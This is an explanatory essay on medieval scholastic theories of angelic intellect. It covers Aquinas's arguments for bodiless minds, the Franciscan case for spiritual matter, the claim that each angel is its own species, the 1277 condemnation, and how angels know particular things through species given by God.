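# Angelic Intellect in Scholastic Thought and the Idea of a Mind Superior to the Human

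## Why medieval philosophers studied minds without bodies

In medieval Christian philosophy, an angel is a created mind without a body. Philosophers also called such a being a "separate substance", meaning something that exists by itself, apart from matter. Between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, the theologians of the European universities (historians call them scholastics) worked out in detail how such a mind would know things, communicate and choose. Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican friar (about 1225 to 1274), gave the fullest account. Henry of Ghent, John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham disputed parts of it in the following decades. Some recent writers have compared these angels with computers and with artificial superintelligence, an intellect that would far outperform humans in virtually all domains.

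The scholastic debate about angels is mostly about intellect, the power to understand what things are, as distinct from sensing or imagining them. A person sees particular dogs and, by intellect, understands what a dog is. Aquinas thought that humans get the material for such understanding through their senses. He also held that angels have no senses yet know more than any human does. Much of the theory is an attempt to explain how this is possible.

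### Messengers, movers and ranks

The Hebrew word *mal'ak*, translated as "angel", first meant "messenger". Bonino (2024), in *Angels in Christian Theology*, describes the angels of the older biblical books as servants whom God sends to watch over nations, protect travellers and punish cities, and who attend him as a court. Many of them look like pagan gods demoted to servants of the one God. After the Jewish exile in Babylon, under Persian and then Greek influence, their numbers grew and a few acquired names, such as Michael, Gabriel and Raphael. Very little in these texts concerns what an angel is or how it thinks.

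Aristotle arrived at the idea of bodiless minds through astronomy. He believed that the heavens were nested spheres that turn forever, and that each everlasting motion needs an unmoving, immaterial mover. He counted 55 motions, or 47 without some extra movements of the sun and moon, but left the exact number to better astronomers. Bazán (2010) explains in *On Angels and Human Beings* that Aristotle was firmer on the rule that there are exactly as many movers as motions. Aquinas rejected this rule. He saw no reason why every separate substance should have a sphere to turn, and he thought the theory made spirits serve bodies.

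Latin readers encountered Aristotle alongside Arabic works that had developed his ideas considerably. Avicenna, the Persian philosopher who died in 1037, turned Aristotle's celestial movers into a chain of "intelligences". The first comes from God, and its thinking produces a second intelligence and a heavenly sphere. The second does the same, and so on down to the last, which supplies forms to the world below the moon. The *Book of Causes*, a short Arabic adaptation of the Greek philosopher Proclus that long circulated in Latin under Aristotle's name, also has a descending order of intelligences, each full of forms.

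The ranking of angels came from a different source. Around the year 500, an unknown Greek-speaking Christian wrote a set of treatises under the name of Dionysius the Areopagite, an Athenian whom St Paul had converted. His *Celestial Hierarchy* ranks angels in nine orders, in three groups of three, from the Seraphim, who are in direct contact with God, down to the ordinary angels, who deal with human beings. Light from God passes down from each order to the next. Aquinas believed the author was Paul's convert and treated him as the highest authority on the subject.

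Avicenna spoke of his intelligences as angels, which made it easy to conclude that the prophets and the philosophers had been talking about the same beings. Not every Latin theologian accepted the match, and many feared, as Bonino notes, that it would reduce angels to a piece of cosmic machinery with no role in human salvation. Bonaventure, the leading Franciscan theologian of Aquinas's time, instead centred his account on how angels serve God's saving plans.

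Christian doctrine was also an obstacle to adopting Avicenna's scheme, in which an intelligence produces what lies below it. The early Church had insisted that angels are creatures and create nothing, and in the eighth century John of Damascus called anyone who taught otherwise a mouthpiece of the devil. A maker can know a thing by knowing what he has put into it, as an architect knows a house, but Christian angels have made nothing. Aquinas therefore had to explain their knowledge of the world another way. He chose connatural species, which are likenesses of things present in an angel's mind from its creation.

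### Angels as a university subject

In the 1150s Peter Lombard, a master at Paris, compiled the *Sentences*, four books of theological opinions and problems. It remained the basic manual of theology until the end of the Middle Ages. Ten sections of the second book deal with angels: when and where God made them, what abilities they have by nature, how some of them fell, how they are ranked and what work they do. Anyone who wanted to become a master of theology had to lecture on Lombard's book, and so needed views on these questions. *A Companion to Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, which Tobias Hoffmann edited in 2012, finds that every scholastic master wrote about angels, if only in a commentary on the *Sentences*.

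Aquinas wrote such a commentary early in his career. In his later *Summa theologiae*, a survey of the whole of theology, he devoted fifteen consecutive questions to angels, including five on their knowledge. Further on in the work, he wrote nine more on how angels act on each other, on bodies and on human beings.

Most of this writing has the form of a disputed question, which began as a live exercise. A master posed a yes-or-no question. The participants argued for one side, usually the one he was going to reject, and someone cited an authority for the other. The master then gave his own answer, with reasons, and replied to each of the opening arguments, saying what was wrong or right in it. Written works kept this order: objections, a brief citation to the contrary, the answer, and the replies.

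In one article of the *Summa*, Aquinas asks whether human beings get intellectual knowledge from the things they sense. He presents an objection, drawn from Augustine, that a body cannot act on a spirit, and sets against it Aristotle's view that our knowledge begins in the senses. Aquinas accepts the objection's principle but sides with Aristotle, because he thinks the mind has a power that makes up for what the body cannot do. A sentence taken from the objections is therefore often the opposite of what Aquinas believed, but the objections are still worth reading because they shape his answer.

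### What came from scripture and what from argument

Christians believed on the authority of the Bible and the Church that angels exist, that God made them, that they carry out missions and that some turned against him. The Fourth Lateran Council restated in 1215 that God had created spiritual creatures as well as bodily ones. Aquinas also argued for the existence of immaterial beings, but his belief in angels did not depend on these arguments. Bonino reports that interpreters still disagree over whether the arguments are strict proofs or show only that the existence of angels would be fitting.

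The names of the nine orders of angels come from the Bible, but their arrangement comes from Dionysius and does not fit every biblical passage.

Theologians who held that angels have no bodies had no plain biblical text to support them. Biblical angels appear to people and talk with them, and for a long time many theologians thought angels had fine, airy bodies, partly to account for those appearances and partly because they believed only God could be wholly free of matter. Aquinas's contrary view rests on argument, as does almost everything he wrote about how an angel's mind works. This includes his claims that an angel has its knowledge from the start, that it does not reason step by step, and that it knows through "intelligible species", a term not found in the Bible.

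He did not think argument could establish much about these beings. In his commentary on Lombard he wrote that the philosophers had demonstrated nothing about their nature and had said little about it that was even probable. Bazán explains that human concepts start from things we can sense, and nothing we can sense is on the same level as a pure mind. Philosophers might show that such minds exist, but they could mostly say only what they are not.

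### How a human being comes to know an apple

Aquinas describes angels largely by contrast with human knowers, so his account of human knowledge has to come first. That account uses two pairs of terms from Aristotle.

Form is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, and matter is the stuff that receives the form. The matter in an apple was once soil and water, and it will become part of the body of whoever eats the apple, but it is an apple for as long as it has the form of one. Form is more than shape, since a wax apple has the shape of an apple but not its form.

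Act is what a thing already is, and potency is its capacity to become something else. An unripe apple is green in act and red in potency. Cold water is hot only in potency, and only something hot in act, such as a fire, can heat it. Matter and form are an instance of potency and act, because matter is in potency to the forms it can receive, and a form makes it something in act.

On this theory, knowing a thing means taking on its form without its matter. Cory (2018), in *Embodied vs. Non-Embodied Modes of Knowing in Aquinas*, explains this idea through Aquinas's general view that every agent makes something like itself. Fire that ignites a tree turns the wood into fire, while fire that heats iron only makes the iron fiery. Things affect a mind in the second way. A horse, for example, gives the intellect a likeness of horse without turning it into one. Aquinas allows no likeness without a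 causal history, so a person cannot know trees directly if no tree has ever acted on their senses.

Suppose, then, that someone picks up an apple.

In sensation, an apple's colour, texture and smell act on the eyes, skin and nose. These are living bodily organs, so another body can affect them. The separate impressions pass to what Aquinas calls the internal senses, which combine and refine them into a phantasm, an image of that particular apple in the imagination. A phantasm is still bodily (Aquinas places it in the brain) and still represents only one apple.

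The objection about bodies and spirits applies here too. Aquinas places everything that exists on a scale, where higher things have more power to act and are less open to being affected, and he holds that a lower thing cannot act on a higher one. The phantasm is bodily and therefore lower than the immaterial intellect, so it cannot act on the intellect by itself.

He solves this problem by dividing the intellect's work between two powers. The agent intellect, which he likens to a light, is always in act and gives the phantasm a causal power that no image has on its own. The possible intellect receives forms and is in potency to every form it might come to know. With the agent intellect's help, the phantasm produces in the possible intellect a general likeness that fits any apple. This likeness is called the intelligible species, and the process of producing it from the phantasm is called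 abstraction.

Cory argues that abstraction happens when a material thing causes a likeness in something immaterial, and the thing's particular details drop away as a side effect. On her reading, the agent intellect does not compare many apples and pick out what they share, as readers often imagine. If she is right, a single apple could in principle be enough for the mind to abstract from.

The person now understands what an apple is but has not yet affirmed anything about it. That requires a further act, judgement, which Aquinas calls "composing and dividing". The intellect joins two concepts ("this apple is ripe") or separates them ("this apple is not sweet"). It can be right or wrong in the ordinary sense only when it judges, because a concept alone contains no claim.

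The last step is reasoning, or discursive knowledge, in which the mind moves from things it knows to something it did not know. Someone who knows that apples have seeds, and that this is an apple, can conclude that it has seeds without cutting it open. A person can also reason from an effect to an unseen cause, as in Cory's example of someone who sees a flock of birds take fright and infers that a predator is near.

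The intellect still depends on the imagination throughout this process. To think about apples, even years later with no apple in the room, a person has to "turn to phantasms", as Aquinas puts it, and use the general likeness together with images of individual things.

An angel cannot take even the first of these steps, since it has no eye or skin for the apple to act on.

### Thought experiment or unfair comparison

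Religious belief explains why theologians wrote about angels, but it does not fully explain why they wrote so much about how angels think, since their scriptures contain little about it. Dominik Perler argues in *Thought Experiments* (2008) that angels also had a methodological function in late medieval theories of knowledge. A philosopher can consider a mind without a body to work out what belongs to understanding as such and what belongs only to understanding in a body. Cory gives a modern version of the exercise, asking whether a bodiless mind at the premiere of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony would have had the experience we call hearing the music, a different experience of the same sounds, or none at all. Any answer implies a position on what ears and brains contribute to that experience.

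The scholastics constantly compared human knowledge with that of other minds. *Medieval Paradigms of Knowledge*, an article on thirteenth- and fourteenth-century theories of cognition, points out that they analysed knowledge in humans, angels and God. They also used angels to examine questions outside the theory of knowledge. Aquinas asks whether and how an angel can be in a place, and whether it can move from one place to another. Answering these questions requires deciding what place and movement are.

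The scholastics believed in angels, though the modern label "thought experiment" can suggest that they considered angels a convenient fiction. Perler's thesis is about how they used that belief.

Bazán would prefer philosophers to drop the subject. He argues that, by Aquinas's own standards, a sound philosophical proof of separate substances must start from observable effects. The only proofs that do so start from the rotation of the heavenly spheres, which do not exist. The remaining arguments are theological, and he finds them faulty even as theology.

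Bazán's second complaint is about how Aquinas describes human beings. In trying to prove that angels exist, Aquinas wrote that union with a body is "accidental" to an intellectual being, and that the human way of understanding is "imperfect". Bazán thinks both statements clash with Aquinas's better view, that a human being is a single thing made of body and soul, with an intellect suited to that condition. He also thinks the reasoning is circular, because human understanding looks imperfect only next to a perfect kind, which belongs to the beings whose existence the argument was supposed to establish. He concludes that talk of angels tends to "undervalue human nature" by measuring it against superiors who may not exist.

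Cory replies to him in a footnote that recent research has shown the opposite. She writes that medieval philosophers carried out crucial thought experiments about the mind in their work on angels, and that a historian who skips that work will miss part of their philosophy of mind.

This seems right as history, and her own article supports it, since contrasting humans with angels gives her a clearer account of human thought in Aquinas. It doesn't answer Bazán's objection about circularity. But that objection undermines a proof that angels exist, and the comparison doesn't need the proof, just as a physicist can learn from an imagined frictionless surface. The charge of unfairness is harder to settle. It would be justified if humans and angels did the same thing and humans merely did it worse. Most interpreters have read Aquinas that way, but Cory thinks they have misread him.

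## The argument that a mind can exist without matter

Aquinas argued that minds without bodies exist and that they contain no matter of any kind. These claims are separate, since many of his contemporaries agreed that angels have no bodies but held that they contain a special, spiritual matter. Aquinas defends both at the start of the treatise on angels in his *Summa theologiae*, in a question titled *The Substance of Angels Considered Absolutely*.

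### From a complete universe to bodiless minds

Aquinas argues that such minds exist by starting from God's purpose in creating. God, he says, mainly intends the good of what he makes, which consists in resembling him. An effect resembles its cause most fully when it shares the feature through which the cause produced it, as when a hot thing heats another. God creates through intellect and will, so a perfect universe must contain creatures with intellects. But understanding cannot be the act of a body, because every body is tied to one place and time. A perfect universe must therefore contain incorporeal creatures.

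Casey (1989), in *Angelic Interiority*, points out that a universe with humans and no angels would satisfy these premises, because people understand and, on Aquinas's own theory, their intellects do not work through a bodily organ. Casey finds the missing premise a few questions later in the *Summa*, where Aquinas writes that it befits the order of the universe for the highest intellectual creatures to be wholly intellectual, and not partly so like human souls. The conclusion follows once that premise is added, though "befits" is weak support for a proof.

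Aquinas had made a longer case in an earlier work, the *Summa Contra Gentiles*. He first gives six reasons why creation needs intellects. In one, he contrasts a new fire, which has the same form in the same way as the fire that lit it, with a house, which exists in timber and stone differently from how it existed in the builder's mind. He argues that bodies resemble God's ideas only as a house resembles its plan, so there must be created minds for anything in creation to have those ideas as God has them, as things understood.

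Aquinas then offers eight arguments that some of these minds have no bodies. In one, he argues that the human soul outlives its body but exists without it only incidentally, since its nature is to be the form of a body. Whatever is incidental in one thing belongs by nature to something prior, so there must be minds that exist without bodies by nature. Another argument begins with human beings, who combine a mind with a body. Bodies without minds exist, such as stones. The mind is the better of the two and needs the other less, so there is even more reason to expect minds without bodies. Aquinas also argues that human understanding is imperfect, because it depends on phantasms, and that something perfect must come before anything imperfect. Bazán considers this argument circular. Aquinas also uses Aristotle's proof from the rotation of the heavens.

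Several of the eight arguments infer that something exists from the fact that it could. Aquinas observes, for instance, that having a body is not part of being an intellectual substance in general, and concludes that some intellectual substances have none. Being an animal does not require reason either, but people know from observation that some animals lack it. Only one of the arguments includes the premise that would justify the inference, which is that all possible natures exist, since otherwise the universe would be imperfect. Historians call this the principle of plenitude.

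The claim that every possible nature must exist is hard to reconcile with other things Aquinas believed. He held that God created freely, owed no creature existence, and could make things he has not made. Aquinas could reply that the necessity is conditional: if God wants a perfect universe, it must contain every possible nature. But then a perfect universe would leave God nothing further to make. A more modest version requires only that every main level of being exist. Aquinas argues elsewhere in the *Contra Gentiles* that no single kind of creature could resemble God well enough, so God made many kinds in ascending grades. Without angels, there would be a conspicuous gap between God and minds that depend on bodies.

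This is a reasonable guess about what a God who loved order would do. It gives people who doubt that such a God exists no reason to expect angels, and even a believer might wonder how anyone knows which levels a good universe needs. The arguments are better at showing that bodiless minds are possible, provided Aquinas is right that understanding is not something a body does.

### Why understanding is supposed to exclude matter

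Aquinas infers what a thing is from what it does. The intellect can grasp a form only by abstracting it from matter. Understanding is therefore a wholly immaterial activity, and whatever performs it must be wholly immaterial too.

Aquinas gives a fuller version in *On Being and Essence*, an early treatise that the Medieval Sourcebook prints in English. If the intellect contained matter, a form it had abstracted would be in matter again. Aquinas considers the reply that only bodily matter prevents understanding, and that some finer matter might not. He answers that matter is bodily only because it has a bodily form, so the obstacle would have to be the bodily form. Yet the intellect can understand that form as well as any other once it has abstracted it.

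The argument depends on Aquinas's rule that a mind can take on a thing's form without becoming that thing. The Greek philosopher Empedocles thought that we know earth by the earth in us and fire by the fire in us. Aquinas says this would be right if minds received forms as matter does.

One of Aquinas's own examples raises a difficulty for this argument. In *On Being and Essence* he argues against Averroes, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle, who had inferred from the generality of thoughts that all humans share one intellect. Aquinas replies that a thought can be general in what it represents and still be a particular item in a particular mind. He compares it to a statue that represents many men. The statue is a single piece of matter, and it is general only in its relation to the men it resembles. But if a bronze statue can represent many men, a material thing might also have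 general thoughts, so the generality of a thought does not show that the thinker is immaterial.

Aquinas would answer that a statue understands nothing. On his theory, to know a thing is to have its form itself and not merely a representation of it. That reply is fair within his theory of knowledge, but it makes the premise depend on that theory. A reader who thinks that minds work with representations has no reason yet to grant that a mind must lack matter.

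### The case for spiritual matter

Whether spiritual creatures contain matter became one of the main disputes between Aquinas and his Franciscan contemporaries. Avicebron, the Latin name for the eleventh-century Jewish philosopher Solomon ibn Gabirol, had taught in his *Fons vitae* ("Fountain of Life") that such creatures contain matter as well as form. Historians call this view universal hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form. In her introduction to an issue of the *Revista Española de Filosofía Medieval* (2024), Lydia Schumacher names Avicebron as the source from which Franciscans took up the question.

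As Toth (2024) explains in *What's the Matter with Angels?*, the Franciscans attributed matter to angels to account for change. They did not imagine angels as made of thin vapour. In Aristotle's physics, matter is whatever persists when a thing loses one form and takes on another. Angels also change, since they acquire new acts of will and some of them fell, so Bonaventure concluded that they must contain matter. He also thought that without matter, nothing would distinguish one individual angel from another, and an angel would be pure actuality, as only God is.

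Peter John Olivi, a Franciscan of the next generation, argued that Aristotle's only reason for believing in matter was that ordinary bodies change. Anyone who says angels can change without matter has therefore given up the reason for believing in matter anywhere. Peter Auriol, writing around 1316, argued that an angel's mind can receive any intelligible form, and that whatever receives a form must lack it beforehand. Something in that mind must then be pure potency, with no form of its own, which is how Aristotelians describe the most basic matter.

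The defenders of spiritual matter disagreed about whether it was the same kind of matter that bodies have. Bonaventure held that all creatures have the same kind, and so did Gonsalvo of Spain, who taught in Paris shortly after 1300. Olivi, Auriol and another Franciscan, Peter of Trabibus, thought that angels have a different kind from bodies. Trabibus reasoned that nobody could make a cat out of the matter of a small droplet, so bodily matter must already have some extension, while spiritual matter has none. Gonsalvo objected that matter has no features of its own, so nothing could make one kind differ from another. Trabibus replied that matter must have some slight actuality in itself.

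Aquinas argues against the view that everything shares a single matter. One portion of matter cannot be both a body and a spirit, so bodies and spirits would need different portions. Only things with size can be divided into portions, so the matter of angels would have size. This is a serious problem for Bonaventure's account but does not affect Olivi's. Against Olivi, Aquinas has to rely on the claim that understanding excludes matter of every kind.

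Aquinas also explains Avicebron's mistake. Avicebron noticed that we can think of what angels and bodies have in common separately from what distinguishes them, and he took these to be two components of the angel, its matter and its form. Aquinas objects that we can separate in thought what is not separate in the thing itself.

Richard Rufus of Cornwall, one of the first Latin commentators on Aristotle's physics, reviewed the arguments about whether angels have matter at length and wrote, "I do not know." In one commentary he accepted matter in angels, but there he used the word loosely for anything that has the capacity to be otherwise. Aquinas could have agreed with that, since he too thought that angels have potency, but he needed to explain how they could have potency without matter in the strict sense.

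### How an angel falls short of God

He found one in the difference between what a thing is (its essence) and the fact that it exists (its existence). Someone can understand what a human being or a phoenix is without knowing whether there are any. Existence is therefore not part of those essences and must come to them from outside.

In *On Being and Essence*, Aquinas argues that essence and existence are distinct in everything except a thing whose essence is to exist, and that there could be at most one such thing. Several things of the same kind must differ somehow. One might have an added feature that another lacks, or they might be in different pieces of matter. But a thing that is nothing except existence cannot take on an added feature or be in matter, because it would then be existence plus something else.

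Nothing can give itself existence, since it would have to exist before it existed. Anything whose existence is distinct from its essence must therefore receive existence from something else, and the series of causes must end in a being that is existence alone, which is God. An angel's essence is pure form, but it still receives existence from God. Whatever receives something is in potency to it, so angels have both potency and act even though they have no matter.

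Aquinas compares an angel to a hypothetical whiteness that exists by itself rather than in a wall or a swan. Nothing would limit it as whiteness, but it would still be only whiteness. An angel likewise has the whole of its own nature, with no matter to restrict it, but that nature is one limited way of existing.

Aquinas accused Avicebron of finding two ingredients in a thing wherever the mind can form two thoughts, but he seems to do the same with the phoenix. Someone can think of a phoenix without thinking that it exists, but this shows something about thinking, not necessarily about the phoenix. This is also an odd premise for an argument about angels, because Aquinas denies that we grasp their essences as they are. The claim that at most one thing can be its own existence better supports a distinction between an angel's essence and its existence. If it holds, two angels cannot both be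 their own existence, whatever anyone can imagine.

The distinction explains how an angel can depend on God for its being, but not how it can change its mind, which was Olivi's question. To explain that, Aquinas also distinguishes an angel's substance from its powers, and those powers from their acts. A will can be in potency to an act it has not yet performed. Olivi would have said that this kind of potency is what he meant by matter, so the dispute is partly about a word. But the two really did disagree about whether receiving a thought is at all like receiving the form of fire.

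Aquinas also concludes that angels cannot die a natural death. Things perish when their form separates from their matter, as a bronze ring stops being round when someone melts it. Roundness itself cannot lose its roundness, and an angel is likewise a form, with no matter to separate from. God could still end an angel's existence by ceasing to sustain it, but nothing within the angel tends toward nonexistence.

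### One angel to a species

If angels have no matter, it is unclear what distinguishes one angel from another, a problem Bonaventure also raised. Aquinas's answer, one of his strangest conclusions, is that each angel is its own species. "Species" here means a kind of thing, such as horse or human, and not the "intelligible species" by which a mind knows.

Things of the same kind have the same form, so there can be many of them only because that form is in different matter. Two drops of water may be exactly alike, but they are different portions of matter. Aquinas writes that because angels have no matter, no two of them can belong to the same species, just as there could not be two whitenesses that existed apart from all white things. In *On Being and Essence* he credits Avicenna with the same view.

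Angels that differ in kind also differ in rank. Aquinas adopts Aristotle's comparison of species to numbers, where adding or subtracting one always gives a different number. Each kind of angel has its own grade of being, so no two angels are equal. Aquinas considers the objection that a sharper mind differs from a duller one only in degree. He replies that this would be true if both had the same form at different intensities, but angels differ in kind, as fire differs from air. Casey takes this to mean that each angel has its own kind of intelligence. Aquinas thought there were more angels than material things, so on his view most kinds in the universe consist of a single being without a body.

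In the *Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas adds reasons why it is good for each angel to be the only one of its species. Animal species need many members to survive the deaths of individuals, but angels cannot die. He believed that the sun and the moon are each the only member of their species. A new species also adds more to the universe than another member of an existing one. These reasons might explain why God would choose not to make two angels of the same species, but only the argument from matter implies that it is impossible.

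Human souls look like a counterexample, since Aquinas thinks that they too contain no matter, yet one species has many of them. He replies that a soul is by nature the form of a particular body, becomes an individual in that body, and remains that individual after death. Gonsalvo thought this reversed the proper order. He argued that bodies exist for the sake of souls, and that a soul must already be distinct before it can be the soul of one body and not another. If so, something other than the body makes souls many, and the same thing might do so for angels. He added that angels love one another and rejoice together, which members of different species, such as a deer and a cow, do not do.

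### The condemnation of 1277 and later critics

On 7 March 1277, three years to the day after Aquinas died, the bishop of Paris, Stephen Tempier, prohibited the teaching of 219 theses. Anyone who taught them or listened to them faced excommunication unless he reported himself within seven days. Many of the theses concerned separate substances. De Wulf's *History of Medieval Philosophy* connects numbers 81, 96 and 191 with Aquinas's doctrine of individuals. According to these theses, God could not make several intelligences of one species because intelligences have no matter, God cannot multiply individuals of one species without matter, and forms can be divided only through matter.

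Aquinas had called it impossible for two angels to share a species, and he held that God's power does not extend to what is impossible in itself. He was therefore committed to a view very like one Tempier condemned. It is less clear whether Tempier was aiming at him. The bishop named nobody and complained only of scholars in the faculty of arts, while Aquinas was a theologian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the *Condemnation of 1277*, Roland Hissette looked for the sources of the condemned theses among the arts masters alone, while John Wippel argues that some came from Aquinas's writings. Henry of Ghent, by his own account, sat on the commission of theologians that advised Tempier.

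Historians have also found evidence of a separate inquiry into Aquinas that began the same month. Tempier apparently dropped it on orders from Rome, though some historians now doubt that it took place. Pope John XXII made Aquinas a saint in 1323, and two years later a new bishop of Paris lifted the condemnation insofar as it affected Aquinas's teaching.

The bishop's ban made theologians ask whether there is any contradiction in two angels of one kind, though it did not show that the argument against them was bad. Duns Scotus, in his *Ordinatio*, the revised version of his lectures on Lombard, notes that those who make matter or quantity the source of individuality must deny that there can be two such angels. He rejects their premise because many things have matter, so matter cannot be the ultimate reason why a thing is this one and not another. Scotus holds that each individual has a positive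 feature of its own, later called its "thisness", which makes the common nature into this particular thing. Angels can have such features just as material things can. He also argues that if God destroyed the only angel of some kind, he could create a different individual of that kind, so the kind was never identical with its one member.

Durandus of Saint-Pourçain, an early fourteenth-century critic from Aquinas's own Dominican order, thought that even Scotus was needlessly looking for something extra that makes a nature individual. He held that only individuals exist outside the mind, so whatever makes a nature exist also makes it individual. On this view, the existence of two angels of the same kind needs no special explanation.

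The twentieth-century Thomist Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange, in *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*, instead attributes Scotus's position to a belief in spiritual matter. This explanation is doubtful. A set of questions on the soul that defends spiritual matter is sometimes attributed to Scotus, but Toth reports doubts about whether Scotus wrote it, partly because it conflicts with what he says elsewhere. The case for several angels in one species also does not depend on spiritual matter. Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit who died in 1617, agreed with Aquinas that angels have no matter and with Scotus that one species can include many angels.

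Garrigou-Lagrange defends Aquinas by arguing that if a form that is not in matter can have several instances, then perhaps existence that nothing receives can too, and Aquinas loses his proof that there is only one God. This matters to someone who relies on that proof, but Scotus did not. He argued that there is only one God because God is infinite, a reason that does not apply to angels, since no angel is infinite.

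## How an angel knows things it never learned

For Aquinas, a mind knows a thing by having a likeness of it. In Question Eight of his disputed questions *On Truth*, he holds that when two things are alike, either one caused the other or a single cause gave both the same form.

Most ordinary knowledge is caused by the thing known, as when a dog causes a likeness of itself in someone who sees it. An architect's knowledge works in the opposite direction, since the architect's idea causes a house that is like the idea. An angel cannot know things in either way, because no body can affect it and it creates nothing.

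Aquinas was nevertheless certain that angels know about dogs, because humans do, and he thought it unreasonable that a higher mind should miss something a lower one knows. The Bible also puts angels in charge of individual people, whom they could not guard without knowing them. He therefore turned to the remaining explanation, a common cause.

### Likenesses that come from God

In *Of The Medium Of The Angelic Knowledge*, one of the questions on angels in his *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas argues that an angel cannot know everything by knowing itself, as God does. An intellect can in principle know anything that exists, so whatever equips it fully for knowing must somehow contain everything. God's essence does because it is infinite, but an angel's essence is one limited kind of thing. By looking at itself, an angel could learn what other things have in common with it, but not what is peculiar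 to each. To know that, it needs further likenesses, called intelligible species.

Some thinkers held that angels get their species from things. Aquinas replies in *On Truth* that angels would then need senses, and so bodies. One objection is that an angel's mind has a stronger light than a human mind, so it should be at least as good at abstraction. He answers that a form that exists in matter has to pass through an imagination before any intellect, however strong, can take it up, and an angel has no imagination.

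Others thought that an angel has no stored likenesses and shapes itself to fit whatever is present. Aquinas objects that a mind can do this only with forms it already has. People can picture a golden mountain they have never seen, but only because they already have images of gold and mountains.

Aquinas concludes that God gives angels their species, the likenesses by which they know things, when he creates them. God's ideas of the things he makes are the source of both these likenesses and the forms by which the things exist. An angel's likeness of a dog resembles the dog because both come from the same idea. Aquinas compares the human intellect to a blank tablet, and the angelic intellect to a painted tablet or a mirror.

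In the *Summa*, Aquinas supports this account of connatural species with a comparison from astronomy. Matter on earth takes on one form after another, but he believed the heavenly bodies had all the form they could have from the start. Human minds likewise fill up gradually, while an angel's natural capacity is full from the beginning. He also argues that souls must get their knowledge through bodies, because otherwise they would have bodies for no purpose. Angels have no bodies, so they receive their knowledge directly from God.

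The comparison with the heavens is no longer convincing because the astronomy behind it has been abandoned. The remaining argument works by elimination and is only as strong as its premise that bodies cannot affect a mind without senses.

### One dog, two routes

Cory illustrates the difference between human and angelic knowledge with a sick dog called Fido. A human vet has abstracted a general likeness of dog. Through it she knows what a healthy dog is and which illnesses dogs get, but nothing about Fido. She has to look at him, feel his stomach and apply what she knows about dogs in general. An angelic vet would know Fido, his illness and the cure through its species of dog alone.

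Aquinas agreed that the species in a human mind cannot do this, so he had to explain how those in an angel's mind could. He considered two easier theories and rejected them.

Avicenna had said that God and the angels know individual things through their universal causes, the way an astronomer knows of a coming eclipse from the motions of the heavens. In *Of The Angel's Knowledge Of Material Things*, another question of the *Summa*, Aquinas points out that the astronomer's calculations don't tell him that an eclipse is happening now, and that he has to look at the sky to know this. A guardian angel has to know what is happening here and now, so knowing causes is not enough.

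Other writers proposed that angels have general forms of the whole order of the universe and apply them to individuals. Aquinas answers in *On Truth* that nobody can apply general knowledge to a thing without already being aware of it. A vet can apply her general knowledge of dogs to Fido because she sees him. An angel has no sight, so it would have to know Fido before it could apply its general forms to him, and that knowledge is what the proposal was supposed to explain.

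Aquinas's own explanation begins with craftsmen. A carpenter gives a table its form but does not make the wood, so his idea of the table is a likeness of the form only and fits any table of the same design. To know this particular table, he has to see it, like anyone else. Cory gives the example of the architect Frank Lloyd Wright, who designed the house Fallingwater. If Wright had never gone to see it, he would have known from his plan only about a house of a certain type.

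Aquinas argues that if a carpenter made a table's wood as well as its form, his idea would be a likeness of both. Matter distinguishes one table from another of the same design, so he would know the individual table through his idea. God makes both the form and the matter of everything, so his ideas extend to individuals, as do the copies of them that he places in angels' minds. Aquinas holds that these immaterial copies can represent material things because a likeness need not exist in the same way as the thing it represents.

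God's idea of dogs extends to the matter of each one, and when he creates an angel, he gives it a likeness of that idea. When Fido comes into the world ages later, he resembles the species, or likeness, that the angel already has. The angel can then know him, including his colour, his limp and his illness, although nothing has passed from him to the angel. For the same reason, his distance from the angel makes no difference. Aquinas says that angels move from place to place to act, not to find things out.

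It is hard to accept Aquinas's claim that when a new human being comes to exist, an angel begins to know him through the species it already has, with no change in itself regarding him. The same would hold for a dog such as Fido. Suppose someone has always believed that there is a dog in her garden, and one day a dog wanders in. Her belief becomes true, but she has learned nothing. If nothing in the angel's mind changes when Fido is born, it is unclear how the angel can tell that he exists. Aquinas does say that the angel "begins to assimilate itself" to the new individual, which sounds like a new act of knowing, but he does not say what prompts it.

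### Why higher angels need fewer species

According to Aquinas, all angels know the natural world, but the higher ones know it through fewer species, each of which covers more. God knows everything through his essence alone. Created minds are less perfect and need many likenesses, and the further a mind is from God, the more it needs. Aquinas finds a faint parallel among human beings. Some people cannot grasp a truth until someone has explained every part of it, while others understand a great deal from a few words. Similarly, an architect directs a whole building from one plan, while the workmen under him each need a separate craft.

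In his most concrete example, a higher angel might know every kind of animal through a single intelligible species of animal, while a lower angel would need many.

Aquinas denies that this makes the higher angel's knowledge worse, because "universal" can describe either what a mind knows or the means by which it knows. Knowing only the general nature of a thing is imperfect, so someone who knows only that a man is an animal knows very little about him. But knowing each thing in detail through one general means is better than needing a separate means for each.

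### What an angel can consider at once

An angel never has to learn what it can know by nature, but it is not always thinking about all of it. In *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, Aquinas distinguishes someone who has not yet learned a subject from someone who has learned it but is not thinking about it. In its knowledge of the natural world, an angel can be like the second person but never like the first. An angel's will determines which species it uses.

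An angel can store many intelligible species but can fully use only one at a time. Aquinas explains in *On Truth* that a thing can be white and sweet at once because it has separate capacities for colour and flavour, but it cannot be both triangular and square because these are two ways of fulfilling the same capacity. All intelligible species, whatever they represent, fulfil the one capacity of the intellect. The angel can, however, consider together everything that falls under a single species, just as many bodies can resemble a single shape. Aquinas adds that the angels who see God see at once everything they see in him, because his essence is then their single means of knowing.

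An example invented for this report shows how these two rules combine. In a world with sixteen kinds of animal, four each of mammal, bird, fish and insect, there are ten animals of each kind, and three angels know all 160 in detail. The lowest angel has one intelligible species for each kind, the middle angel has one for each of the four groups, and the highest has one for all the animals.

| Angel | Species it has | Kinds it can consider together | Animals it can consider together | Acts it needs to go through them all |
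|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Highest | 1 | 16 | 160 | 1 |

The lowest angel can consider Fido and the other nine dogs together, but needs another intelligible species to consider the cats. The middle angel can consider all forty mammals at once, and the highest can consider every animal. The lowest angel can still know that a dog is not a cat. Aquinas says that an angel who knows that a man is not a stone grasps the two as one object, much as people understand the subject and predicate of a sentence together.

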